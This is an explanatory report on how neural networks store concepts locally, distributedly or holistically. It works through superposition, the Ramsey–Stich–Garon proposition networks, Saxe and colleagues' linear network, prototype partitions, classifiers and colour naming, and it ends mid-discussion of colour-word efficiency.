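# Holistic and local representation in deep networks: how a capacity limit makes each learned concept depend on the others

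## What do local, distributed and holistic representation mean?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns from examples to turn inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into outputs, such as labels or further words. During training it learns to distinguish many things, such as dogs from wolves or past tense from present, but its capacity for doing so is limited. Researchers have long asked where in the network each learned concept is stored. In a local representation, the concept has a part of the network to itself. In a distributed representation, it is spread across many parts and shares each of them with other concepts. Holistic representation is a different kind of claim, that how a network represents one concept depends on the network's capacity and on what else it learned at the same time.

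The claim matters most to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what trained networks do from their internal workings. Researchers in that field look for the part of a network that represents a concept so that they can monitor or change it. If the concept's form depends on what else the network has learned, a finding about it holds only when the concept is learned alongside those same things, rather than for the concept in general.

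### Neurons, directions and concepts

A network consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, one number for each input to the network. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the errors in the output. The weights and a few added constants are the network's parameters.

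In a layer of two neurons, a picture might give the first neuron an activation of 0.6 and the second 0.8. These two numbers are the coordinates of a point on a plane with one axis for each neuron. This plane is the layer's activation space. A layer of a thousand neurons has a space with a thousand axes, and the geometry works the same way. A direction is a line through this space. To measure how far an activation pattern extends along a direction, we multiply each neuron's activation by the direction's coordinate on that neuron's axis and add the results. Each neuron's axis is also a direction, but most directions combine several neurons.

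In this report, a concept is a class of inputs, or a property, that a network can distinguish and use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across different contexts, and doesn't require that people have a name for it. Much of the literature says "feature" instead. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) weighed three definitions of a feature and leaned towards defining it as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular. It also depends on the network's size, since a property that gets its own neuron in a large network may have to share one in a small network.

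Elhage and colleagues call a representation linear if every concept has a direction and the activation pattern is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its concept on the current input. Barez and colleagues treat linearity as a useful approximation. Many concepts can be read along a single direction, but researchers have found some that no single direction captures.

### Local and distributed representation

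The standard definitions come from *Distributed Representations*, a 1986 chapter by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart. A local representation uses one unit for each entity. A distributed representation uses a pattern of activity over many units for each entity, and each unit helps represent many entities. Both conditions are required, so a concept with fifty neurons that represent nothing else is not distributed in this sense.

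The simplest illustration from Hinton and colleagues is a dot on a square. The local scheme divides the square into small zones that do not overlap and assigns one unit to each, so a single active unit identifies the dot's position. With 100 units the grid is ten by ten, which fixes the position to a tenth of the side. Halving the error takes 400 units, because accuracy grows only with the square root of the number of units. In the distributed scheme the zones are large, overlapping circles. A dot activates every unit whose circle contains it. Each unit gives only a rough position, but together they narrow it down to the small patch where all the active circles overlap. Accuracy now grows in proportion to both the number of units and the radius of the circles, so larger circles locate the dot more precisely even though each unit alone is less precise. Hinton and colleagues add that this works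 only while dots are few and far apart. Once several fall inside the same circles, the active units no longer determine which combination of dots is present.

They also built a small network to test whether a distributed code could handle arbitrary pairings. It had to link 20 three-letter strings to 20 randomly chosen "meanings" through a middle layer of 20 units, each involved in many words. After long training it gave the right meaning 99.9% of the time. When they removed one middle unit, several words became slightly less reliable, but none was lost entirely. The network made 140 errors in 10,000 tests, and 83 of those were exactly the meaning of some other word. A network with one unit per word would have lost one word completely and kept the rest intact.

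"Distributed" covers more than one arrangement. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) separates two of them with an example borrowed from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, in which on-off neurons represent four shapes in four colours. A local code needs 16 neurons, one for each coloured shape. A compositional code needs eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a red circle switches on two of them. A dense code needs only four, because four on-off neurons have 16 possible patterns, one for each coloured shape. The last two codes are both distributed in the ordinary sense, but only in the compositional code can each neuron be interpreted without knowing the state of the others.

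In traditional proposals about memory in the brain, either each concept has one neuron or every concept is spread over all neurons. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, rejected both extremes, though the compact code he preferred derives from the one-neuron view.

### Holistic representation

The terms "local" and "distributed" describe how a trained network actually represents a concept, while "holistic" describes how that representation would change under different conditions. A representation is holistic if it would be different had the network been trained with fewer neurons, or without some of the other concepts, but with the same examples of the concept itself. The more it would differ, the more holistic it is.

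A representation can be distributed without being holistic. In ASCII, the old standard code for text in computers, the letter C is 1000011. The code is distributed because only the whole string identifies the letter, and individual bits are shared with other letters. The final 1, for example, also occurs in the codes for A and E. But the code is not holistic, because a committee fixed the table in advance. C would be 1000011 whether a text contained no Ds or almost nothing but Ds.

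A Huffman code instead saves space by giving short codes to common letters and long codes to rare ones. The procedure joins the two rarest letters into a group, treats the group as one letter with their combined frequency, and repeats until everything is in one group. A letter's code has one bit for each join the letter goes through. Suppose a text contains A twelve times, B six times, and C and D three times each. C joins D, then that pair joins B, and then the three join A, so C needs 3 bits. If every D is removed from the text, C joins B and the pair joins A, so C needs only 2 bits.

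| Letter counts in the text (A, B, C, D) | Bits needed (A, B, C, D) |
|---|---|
| 12, 6, 3, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 3 |
| 12, 6, 3, none | 1, 2, 2, none |
| 7, 7, 3, 7 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |

One cannot work out the code for C from facts about C alone. In the last row, C still makes up exactly 1/8 of the text, but its code drops from 3 bits to 2 because the other letters have become equally common. The 21-letter text doesn't show this on its own, because C's share also rises there, from three letters in 24 to three in 21.

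A representation can also be both local and holistic, because when space is limited, whether a concept gets its own dimension can depend on which other concepts there are to represent. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to pass five features of unequal importance through a layer with two dimensions. When the features were frequently active, the network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and did not represent the other three. The third most important feature would presumably have had its own dimension if one of the top two had been absent.

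Neither the code nor the toy network is enough to establish how large trained networks behave. Hinton and colleagues expected that a distributed network could absorb a new item through very small changes to a great many weights, which "need not disrupt the existing representations." A few years later, in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) used small networks that stored lists of propositions to argue for a much stronger kind of dependence.

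### What the budget is counted in

The claim that a concept depends on "how much room there was" needs to specify the kind of room. The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1991 that two concepts are superposed when the same resources represent both. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* explains that, in his view, superposition is a matter of degree, and the degree depends on how one defines and measures the resource. At least four measures are in use, and they do not vary together.

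If each concept needs a different set of at most k neurons, the number of concepts cannot exceed the number of such sets. Ten neurons allow up to ten concepts when each set holds one neuron, 55 when a set may hold up to two, and 175 when it may hold up to three. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) proves this bound for sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a learned list. Different sets of neurons do not guarantee different regions of activation space or give any single neuron a clear meaning.

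Dimensions are the independent directions in which activations can vary. If a layer's 100 neurons form 50 pairs with identical activations, the layer has only 50 dimensions. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. Much of Elhage and colleagues' argument relies on this mathematical fact.

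A third way of counting uses parameters. In *Neural Networks*, a statistical-physics treatment of the subject, each pattern that a network stores rules out some settings of the weights, and the network is full when the volume of permitted settings has shrunk to zero. For simple threshold units with no hidden layers, the limit is two random patterns per incoming connection. In this account, stored patterns compete even if no two of them ever occur together, because a single set of weights has to satisfy them all.

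Information is measured in bits. As Hinton and colleagues point out, a neuron that is either on or off carries 1 bit if it is on half the time, and much less if it is rarely on. A neuron that is on for one input in a hundred carries about 0.08 bits, so a local code for rare things leaves most of its neurons' capacity unused. *Conceptual capacity and effective complexity of neural networks* (2021) compares adding a neuron to adding a digit to a binary number, since each new neuron could double the number of things the network can distinguish. Correlated neurons add less than this, and neurons in a trained network are generally correlated.

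Anyone who claims that a concept depends on the budget therefore needs to say which budget they mean. Storing each activation with more decimal places adds bits but no neurons, and duplicating every neuron adds neurons and parameters but no dimensions.

### Superposition, interference and polysemantic neurons

The number of dimensions is the limit that matters most in what follows, and three terms describe what happens when a layer has too few. Suppose the layer with two neurons from earlier has to carry three concepts. The first gets the direction (1, 0), the axis of the first neuron, and the second gets (0, 1), the axis of the second neuron. No third direction is at right angles to both, so the third concept has to take a direction such as (0.6, 0.8), which has a component along each of the other two.

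This is superposition, in which the layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all at right angles. Van Gelder's older use of the word was broader and covered any sharing of resources. In the narrower sense, if W is the matrix whose columns are the concepts' directions, superposition is present exactly when WᵀW, which lists the overlap between each pair of directions, has no inverse. If W has three columns and only two rows, WᵀW never has an inverse.

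Now let only the third concept be active, at strength 1. The activations are 0.6 and 0.8. A reading along the third direction correctly gives 1, but readings along the first and second give 0.6 and 0.8, although neither concept is present. These false readings are examples of interference, the error that other active concepts cause in one concept's reading. Interference does little harm when only one concept is active at a time, because the highest reading is always the correct one. It becomes a problem when several are active together. If the first concept is active at strength 0.6 and the second at 0.8, the activations are again 0.6 and 0.8, so it is impossible to tell from them whether these two concepts are active or only the third.

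Superposition therefore suits rare concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives two conditions for it: few concepts are active on any one input, and the task tolerates small errors. Concepts that are frequent, or that safety depends on, may need cleaner directions. The capacity formula in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) gives the fraction of a dimension that each concept gets.

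In the example, the first neuron responds to both the first and third concepts. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several concepts that people regard as unrelated. A well-known case is a unit in an image classifier that responds to cat heads, car bodies, and bees. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the neuron's activation affects the network's behaviour with regard to both concepts.

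Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, but they can also occur without it. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and others in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough of them for every concept to have its own. A polysemantic neuron therefore suggests but does not prove that concepts share limited capacity. Barez and colleagues also regard superposition in large language models as a hypothesis that is not yet established.

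### When does part of a network represent a concept?

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, the philosopher Timo Freiesleben (2023) tries to clarify when a network carries a concept. He distinguishes three views. The first is that networks learn human concepts and store them in single units. The second is that networks learn such concepts but store them holistically. The third is that they represent only conditional probabilities.

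The third view is the most deflationary. Training rewards a classifier only for estimating how probable each label is given an image's pixels, so a network could learn to do this very well, and reliably pick out leopards, without containing anything that corresponds to spots or whiskers. Freiesleben and several co-authors argued for this view in 2022. In his later chapter, he rejects the first view but does not go as far as the third. Engineers routinely get good results by reusing parts of a network trained on one task for another, and he takes this as a sign that networks learn general concepts, some of them human and some not.

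A part of a network must pass two tests, he argues, to represent a concept. The first is coactivation, which means that the part becomes active when the network receives instances of the concept. The second is functional role, which means that removing or manipulating the part removes or changes the concept's effect on the network's predictions. For instance, a part that represents addition would be active whenever the network adds, and without it the network would fail at sums it used to get right. The second test is more demanding, since a neuron can be active for every cat without contributing to the prediction "cat". The part need not be a single neuron, so a direction or a pattern over a whole layer may also pass both tests.

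Freiesleben does not define "holistically", and the word has a different meaning elsewhere than it does here. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) use it for a relation between a model and the world. In their example, a researcher predicts pupils' mathematics grades. With a simple formula based on the grade in Portuguese, she can interpret the number 0.77 in the formula as the strength of the link between the two subjects. A neural network that uses all the available data about the pupils cuts the average squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but none of its weights can be interpreted this way, and only the model as a whole represents anything. Duede (2023) reaches a similar view in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*. He distinguishes the functional sense of "representation", in which an activation pattern affects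 behaviour, from the relational sense, in which a part of a model stands for a part of the world. He finds no good reason to believe that units and weights in general represent anything in the relational sense. Both views could be true of a network whose concepts stayed exactly where they were however one changed its size or training data, so they are not evidence that concepts depend on each other. What follows is mostly about the functional sense.

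Freiesleben's tests are still useful for checking the dependence claim, but they apply to a single trained network, whereas the claim is about differences between networks. One would need to train one network with a set of concepts and another with one concept fewer, find the part of each that passes both tests for the concept of interest, and compare the two parts. They will nearly always differ somewhat, because training starts from random weights, and two runs on identical data can put the same concept on different neurons. A fair comparison would use properties that don't depend on which particular neurons represent the concept, such as how many neurons it involves or how much its direction overlaps with those of other concepts. It would also repeat the training with the same concepts to measure how much these properties vary by chance.

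## If a network learns one more item, what changes in how it stores the others?

Ramsey and colleagues made nearly this comparison in 1990. They trained one small network to judge whether 16 propositions were true and another to judge the same 16 plus one more, then compared the weights. They concluded that neither network stores any proposition in a separate part. It is less clear whether their comparison shows that the extra proposition changed how the network stored the others. For a simpler kind of network, one can calculate the answer exactly.

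### Network A and Network B

Each network had 16 input units, a middle layer of four hidden units, and one output unit. Each input was a proposition coded as 16 ones and zeros, the first eight for the animal and the last eight for the property. For example, "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 (dogs) followed by 00001111 (fur). Ten propositions were true, such as "Cats have paws" and "Fish have gills", and six were false, such as "Fish have legs". An output close to 1 counted as "true" and an output close to 0 as "false".

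Ramsey and colleagues trained the network by backpropagation, the standard method, which works out how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts it to reduce that error. They stopped when every true proposition gave an output above 0.9 and every false one an output below 0.1. They trained Network B the same way, but added a 17th proposition, "Fish have eggs", which counted as true.

Every answer from Network A depends on many weights and hidden units, and each weight contributes to the answers for many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues therefore describe the information as "stored holistically and distributed throughout the network." The differences between A and B were "many and widespread", and they could not identify any of them as the record of "Fish have eggs". They contrast these networks with a semantic network, an older kind of memory model that stores each proposition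 as a separate node with labelled links, so deleting one node leaves the rest unchanged.

Ramsey and colleagues used Network A to make an argument about belief. Suppose Inspector Clouseau knows that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train no longer runs, and either fact would show that the butler is lying. In everyday psychology, it makes sense to ask which of the two beliefs led him to his conclusion. Ramsey and colleagues argue that this question has no clear meaning for a network like A, because the same weights store both beliefs. They conclude that if human memory works like Network A, beliefs as we ordinarily think of them do not exist, but they do not claim that human memory does work this way.

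### Objections and replies

Some critics objected that the networks were too small to be models of memory, could not generalise, and could not learn one fact at a time as people do. Ramsey and colleagues answered the objection about generalisation with a test in which Network A classed "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though it had not been trained on either sentence. They answered the other two objections by saying that their thesis was only about what follows if such models are right.

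Another objection was that the network might contain separate records that are hard to see. A word processor can scatter one sentence over many memory addresses, yet someone who knew the addresses could erase that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they could not rule out such hidden records and that finding them would seriously undermine their argument, but they left it to the critics to show that the records were likely to exist.

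Others proposed that the record of a proposition is the activation pattern it produces in the hidden units. Each proposition produces four values, which give it its own point in a four-dimensional activation space. For "Dogs have fur" the values were 21, 75, 73 and 12. Ramsey and colleagues replied that a belief lasts while nobody is thinking about it, whereas an activation pattern exists only while the network is processing that input. The network's disposition to produce the pattern does last, but all such dispositions rest on the same weights, so one cannot be active while another is inactive. A short-lived activation pattern is still a good candidate for how a network represents a concept while using it, because these replies are about what a belief is.

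Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts that these networks have no separate part for each proposition, but denies that the representation of a particular proposition therefore plays no causal role. Something can be spread over many parts and still have effects of its own. Her example is the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which has a distinct effect on the body even if the chemical structures that make it up have no distinct role in biochemistry.

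Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, offered a counterexample, which Egan describes as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation. A defender of the original argument could answer that a representation that can be added or deleted separately is not truly distributed. The philosopher Andy Clark argued instead that people make no claim about anyone's inner workings when they attribute beliefs. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, replied that what people assume about beliefs is an empirical question, which philosophers cannot settle by reflection alone.

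### Was it the 17th proposition?

None of these critics questioned the comparison itself. Ramsey and colleagues do not mention their networks' starting weights, and different random starting weights lead to different final weights even on identical data. Swapping two hidden units together with all their connections leaves every answer the same, so any solution with four different hidden units has 24 equivalent arrangements, and which one a run reaches depends on chance. If A and B started from different weights, much of the difference between them might also have appeared between two networks trained on the same 16 propositions.

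In the list of codes, no property code in the first 16 propositions has a 1 in either of its first two places. Backpropagation changes a weight in proportion to the activation of the unit it leads from, so the eight weights from those two input units kept their starting values in Network A. A difference between A and B in these weights therefore does not reflect how Network A stores the propositions.

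A better experiment would start both networks from the same weights, present the propositions in the same order, and leave "Fish have eggs" out of one run. Repeating this from many sets of starting weights would show how much the networks vary by chance. If the 17th proposition makes little difference compared with this variation, the network has stored the other 16 in nearly the same way. If it makes about as much difference as changing the starting weights, a single item is enough to make training reach an unrelated solution.

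Even with this control, nearly every weight will differ at least slightly. Each network has 73 parameters (68 weights and five added constants). "Fish have eggs" switches on seven input units, so one training step on it directly changes 37 of the 73. The other 36 come to differ in later steps, because that step changes the errors on the other propositions. Widespread differences are therefore weak evidence unless they are also large or alter the network's answers.

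Network A can even store the 17th proposition without disturbing the others. The ninth input unit is on only for "Fish have eggs", and it has one weight to each of the four hidden units. If these four weights are set so that "Fish have eggs" gives each hidden unit the same total input as "Dogs have fur" does, the hidden units take the same values for both propositions, so the output is also the same, above 0.9. The answers to the first 16 do not change, because the ninth unit is off for all of them. Setting the four weights back is enough to erase the new proposition.

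Backpropagation would probably not have found this solution, which works only because the new proposition happens to have an input unit that was not already in use. If the new proposition had been "Cats have legs", all of its input units would already have been in use. But the solution shows that this kind of network can store a 17th proposition without rearranging the other 16.

### Comparing similarities instead of weights

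If weights vary by chance, one can compare networks by how similar the activation patterns within each network are to each other. Laakso and Cottrell did this in 2000. They recorded the hidden layer's activation pattern for every input and measured the distance between each pair of patterns. They did the same for another network and calculated the correlation between the two lists of distances. A correlation of 1 means the inputs form the same arrangement in both networks, whichever neurons are involved. The method also works when the hidden layers have different sizes. Townsend (2023) describes these experiments in *Representation in Neural Networks* and repeated them with similar results.

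Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort colours into five categories from measurements of reflected light, varying the hidden layer from one unit to ten. Networks with at least three hidden units, the minimum for doing the task satisfactorily, arranged the colours similarly, with correlations of about 0.9 between networks. Their correlation with the arrangement of the raw inputs was only about 0.3, so the networks had not simply copied the input. Networks with five hidden units and different random starting weights had a correlation of 0.93 with each other.

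This is good evidence that very different weights can encode nearly the same structure. It also shows that, above three units, the structure barely depended on the number of neurons. But each comparison was between networks that had learned the same colours, so the experiments did not test what happens to the representations of red and green when a network has one more colour to learn. Comparisons of this kind between large models would have the same gap.

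Townsend's results suggest that a tight limit on capacity matters more. He trained networks to recognise people from photographs, using sets of 10 and 15 people. Networks with 80 hidden units arranged the average positions of the people similarly, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.82. In networks with 5 to 25 hidden units, the correlation fell to 0.07 for both sets, although the networks still recognised the faces accurately. The measure that used every photograph stayed much higher, at 0.83 and 0.74, so networks can score highly on it while arranging the people differently. However, the smaller networks differed from each other in size as well as in their starting weights, so the drop could come from having few units, from comparing networks of different sizes, or from both.

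### A network whose storage can be calculated

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) studies a network simple enough to solve with equations. It has one input unit for each item, a hidden layer, and one output unit for each property. Each unit passes on the weighted sum of its inputs with no threshold, so the network is linear.

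What such a network learns depends on the whole table of items and properties. Saxe and colleagues split the table into patterns using singular value decomposition. Each pattern has a weight for every item, a weight for every property, and an overall strength, s. The patterns add up to the table. One of their tables lists a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four share one property, the animals share another, the plants share a third, and each item has one property of its own. The strongest pattern represents what all four have in common. The next separates animals from plants, and the two weakest separate canary from salmon and oak from rose. The four strengths are in the ratio 2.65 to 1.73 to 1 to 1.

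From a small random start, the network learns a pattern in a time of about (τ/s) ln(s/ε), where s is the pattern's strength in the data, ε is its small initial strength in the network, and τ depends on the learning rate. The network therefore learns strong patterns first, which causes temporary errors. After learning just the two strongest patterns, it outputs 0.5 for whether a salmon can fly, where 1 means yes. This happens only because the canary can fly and the network does not yet distinguish the two animals. The error disappears once it learns the pattern that separates them.

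How the network stores each item depends on the others because they share a hidden layer. In a network that connects items directly to properties, each item has its own weights, so adding a salmon doesn't change how the canary is stored.

Saxe and colleagues also prove that if two networks solve the task with the smallest possible weights, the similarities between their hidden patterns are identical. Networks that start with small random weights come close to this solution, and in simulations their neurons differed but their similarities were nearly the same. Networks that started with large random weights ended with different similarities, even though they computed the same outputs. When the initial weights are small, chance has almost no influence on the similarities, so any change after adding or removing an item must be due to that item.

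Learning the salmon only slightly changes how a network represents the canary if the network has enough hidden units. When a network with at least four hidden units is trained on all four items, its hidden patterns for the canary and the oak are 82 degrees apart. When it is retrained without the salmon, they are 81 degrees apart. Every output for the canary is correct in both cases.

With two hidden units, adding the salmon greatly changes how the network stores the canary. The network can store only the two strongest patterns, so the temporary error about flying becomes permanent. The canary and the salmon share one hidden pattern, and the output for "can fly" is 0.5 for both. Without the salmon, the canary has the same properties, but the two strongest patterns are enough to store it exactly, and its output for "can fly" is 1.

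Lack of room is not the only way in which other items can matter. Saxe and colleagues also consider a category hidden in a large, noisy table. The network can learn it only if its coherence, C, is greater than 1:

C = SNR × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f)

K_o and K_f are the numbers of items and properties in the category, and N_o and N_f are the numbers in the whole table. SNR measures how much more often the category's properties occur among its members than elsewhere. It equals 1 if, for example, they occur 60% of the time among members and 20% of the time elsewhere. With an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties in a table of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties has a coherence of about 1.26, so the network learns it. Adding 1,000 unrelated items lowers the coherence to about 0.89, and the network no longer learns the category at all, even though its members haven't changed and the network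 has plenty of hidden units.

### Room for only one pattern

Saxe and colleagues simulated the table of animals and plants with 16 hidden units for four items, so the network had room for every pattern. Patterns compete when there are too few hidden units to hold them all. Suppose a network with one hidden unit has to learn two items described by two properties, a = (2, 0) and b = (0, 1). These items give one pattern each, with strengths 2 and 1. The network can hold only one pattern, and it minimises its total squared error by keeping the stronger. It outputs (2, 0) for a, which is correct, and (0, 0) for b instead of (0, 1).

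If we add c = (0, 2) and train the network on all three items from the beginning, b and c form a single pattern because both have only the second property. This pattern has strength √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24, which is greater than the strength of a's pattern, 2, so the network keeps it and loses a's. The network correctly outputs (0, 1) for b and (0, 2) for c, but it outputs (0, 0) for a.

Item a has disappeared and b has appeared, although the data for both have not changed. The outcome depends on whether a's strength of 2 is greater than the combined strength of everything that uses the second property. If c had been (0, 1), the combined strength would have been 1.41 and a would have remained.

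### Learning together and learning in sequence

In all these cases, the network learns every item together from the start. When a trained network is given a new item, the result depends on whether it keeps training on the old ones. If a network that has learned a and b then trains on a, b and c, it gradually loses a and ends up as it would have if it had trained on all three from the start. If it trains on c alone, the result is worse.

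| Hidden units | Training | Output for a, correct (2, 0) | Output for b, correct (0, 1) | Output for c, correct (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a and b together | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | not trained |
| 1 | a, b and c together | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| 1 | a and b, then c alone | (0, 2.5) or (0, −2.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | a, b and c together | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | a and b, then c alone | (2, 0) | (0, 1.6) | (0, 2) |

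With one hidden unit, training on c alone shifts the unit's output weights from the first property towards the second. Item a still activates that unit, so it now produces a property it never had, with a sign that depends on the tiny random initial weights. With two hidden units, the network can store all three items perfectly if it trains on them together. Yet training on c alone still raises b's output from 1 to 1.6, because b and c share an output weight and there are no examples of b to correct the error. Damage to old knowledge after new training therefore doesn't by itself show that a network has run out of capacity.

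One remedy is to hold the shared weights fixed. Saxe and colleagues describe how a network can learn a new item by adjusting only the weights from that item to the hidden layer, as the four-weight change to Network A does. With two hidden units, the network then learns c perfectly, and a and b stay as they were. With one hidden unit, a stays as it was, but the network cannot learn c at all, because the fixed output weights can produce only the first property.

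A new property for a familiar item can also be added without disturbing the old answers, by adjusting only the weights from the hidden layer to the new output. But the new fact spreads to other items. If h_i is the hidden pattern of the item that has the new property, the network assigns that property to another item j with strength

h_j · h_i / ‖h_i‖²

When the network learns a new property of item i at strength 1, another item gets that property at a strength equal to the overlap between the two items' hidden patterns, divided by the squared length of h_i, the hidden pattern of item i. In the fully trained network with four items, teaching it a new property of the canary at strength 1 gives the salmon the same property at 0.37, and the oak and the rose at 0.14 each. If the network has learned only the two strongest patterns, the salmon gets the property at strength 1, because its hidden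 pattern is still the same as the canary's.

Changing a large language model raises the same problem. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new examples, often with many of its weights free to change, while model editing alters selected weights to change one fact. In the linear network, unrestricted training damages items that share output weights with the new one, and an edit that holds some weights fixed affects items whose hidden patterns overlap with the new one's. Language models are not linear, so the linear network's numbers do not apply to them. But if the same mechanism operates in them, the side effects would be concentrated among items that the model represents similarly to the changed one. Checking that the model gives the new answer and still answers a few unrelated questions correctly would then miss most of these side effects.

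## How does dividing a shared space make one concept depend on the others?

In the linear network, the canary and the salmon affected each other because they used the same weights. Concepts can also affect each other because they share an activation space. If every point in that space must belong to exactly one concept, one concept's region can grow only where another's shrinks. How far the change spreads depends on whether the other concepts stay in place or shift in response.

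### Regions around prototypes

One simple way to divide a space is to give each concept a prototype, a single typical point, and assign every other point to the nearest prototype. This is called a Voronoi partition. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors used it in his book *Conceptual Spaces* (2000) to explain how a few typical examples can determine how far a concept extends. The dimensions of his spaces are qualities such as hue, brightness and size, and he proposed that natural concepts are convex regions. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If red is a convex region, every shade between two red shades is also red.

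Voronoi regions are convex. The points closer to prototype P than to prototype Q lie on one side of a flat boundary halfway between the two, and P's region is the part of the space on P's side of every such boundary. How far the region extends therefore depends on the positions of the other prototypes as well as P's.

If data points are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1 and two concepts have prototypes at 1/4 and 3/4, the boundary between them is at 1/2. If a third prototype is added at 11/12 and the first two stay where they are, a second boundary forms at 5/6, halfway between 3/4 and 11/12. The new concept takes everything beyond 5/6 from the concept at 3/4 and nothing from the concept at 1/4. With fixed prototypes, a new concept takes space only from the regions it borders.

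However, fixed prototypes usually waste some of the space. Suppose a network has to replace each data point with its prototype while minimizing the mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between the two. If all three prototypes can move, the best positions are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, with boundaries at 1/3 and 2/3.

| Arrangement | Prototypes | Boundaries | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
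| Two concepts | 1/4, 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/48 |
| Third concept added, first two fixed | 1/4, 3/4, 11/12 | 1/2, 5/6 | about 1/62 |
| Three concepts, all free to move | 1/6, 1/2, 5/6 | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/108 |

In the last row, the left-hand region has shrunk from half the line to a third, even though the new concept appeared at the other end. A data point at 0.4 used to belong to the first concept and now belongs to its neighbour.

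In practice, engineers sometimes add a class to a frozen, trained network, which keeps the old prototypes fixed, and sometimes train a new network with the extra class included from the start, which lets all the prototypes move. The definition of a holistic representation concerns the second case, in which even distant concepts can change.

Changes in frequency have a similar effect even when no concept appears or disappears. Suppose a line is divided into twelve regions, none of which may cross the midpoint. A half with n equal regions has a mean squared error of 1/(48n²). If data are equally common in both halves, the best split is six regions each. If data in the left half then become eight times as common as in the right, that split gives an overall error of 1/1,728. Eight regions on the left and four on the right reduce the error to 1/2,304, and no other split does better. The best ratio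 of regions is the cube root of the ratio of the data, and the cube root of 8 is 2. The right half loses a third of its regions although its own data haven't changed. Its remaining four regions are each 1.5 times as wide as before, which makes the error there 2.25 times as large.

On a line, a region has at most two neighbours, but in a layer with many dimensions it can have far more. If a space has n dimensions and no more than n + 1 prototypes, every region borders every other, except in special arrangements such as three prototypes in a row. A new concept can then take space from all the others even if their prototypes stay where they are. Much of that space may contain no data, in which case losing it makes no practical difference.

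### Classifiers

Most image classifiers divide a space this way in their final step. Each class has its own weights and usually a constant, and its score is the weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations plus that constant. The classifier outputs the class with the highest score. A language model chooses among possible next words in much the same way.

Suppose the last hidden layer has two neurons with positive activations, the weights for "cat" are (1, 0), the weights for "dog" are (0, 1), and there are no added constants. An image with activations of 0.6 and 0.5 scores 0.6 for cat and 0.5 for dog, so the network classifies it as a cat. The region for "cat" contains every point at which the first neuron is more active than the second. If we add "wolf", with weights (0.8, 0.8), the same image scores 0.88 for wolf, so the network classifies it as a wolf instead. An image is now classified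 as a cat only if its first activation is more than four times its second. The weights for "cat" have not changed, but its region is much smaller and no longer borders the region for "dog".

In general, the region for class i contains the points x for which

(w_i − w_j) · x + (b_i − b_j) > 0

for every other class j, where w stands for a class's weights and b for its constant. Only differences between classes appear in this condition. One could add the same numbers to the weights of every class without changing any region. The nearest-prototype rule is a special case, in which the weights are the prototype's coordinates and the constant is minus half its squared length.

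Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. With two classes, the image's probabilities are 0.52 for cat and 0.48 for dog. With wolf added, they are 0.31 for cat, 0.28 for dog and 0.41 for wolf. The ratio of cat to dog is still 1.11, because it depends only on the difference between those two scores. Adding a class to a frozen classifier therefore doesn't change the ratios between the probabilities of the old classes.

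Each training example changes the weights of every class, not just its own. If the image is a cat, one step of ordinary training adds a small multiple of the image's activations to each class's weights. The multiple is proportional to 0.69 for cat, −0.28 for dog and −0.41 for wolf, so the three changes add up to zero. The hidden layers also adjust to reduce the same error, which moves the positions of the images as well as the boundaries between classes.

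### Colour words and a budget in bits

Colour words divide a continuous space under a limit that researchers have measured. In *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) used the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 coloured chips. They added similar data for English.

In their model, a speaker has a colour in mind and says one word, and a listener works out the colour from the word. Because people can't tell very similar shades apart, the speaker's meaning is a small cloud of probability around the chip. The cloud lies in a three-dimensional space in which distances between nearby colours roughly match how different they look. Two quantities describe a language, both in bits. Complexity, I(M;W), is the information that the word W carries about the speaker's meaning M. Accuracy,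 I(W;U), is the information that the word carries about the colour U itself. An efficient language minimises

I(M;W) − β I(W;U)

The parameter β (at least 1) is the weight given to accuracy relative to complexity. At β = 1, no naming system does better than one word for all colours. When β is very large, the best system has a separate word for each chip.

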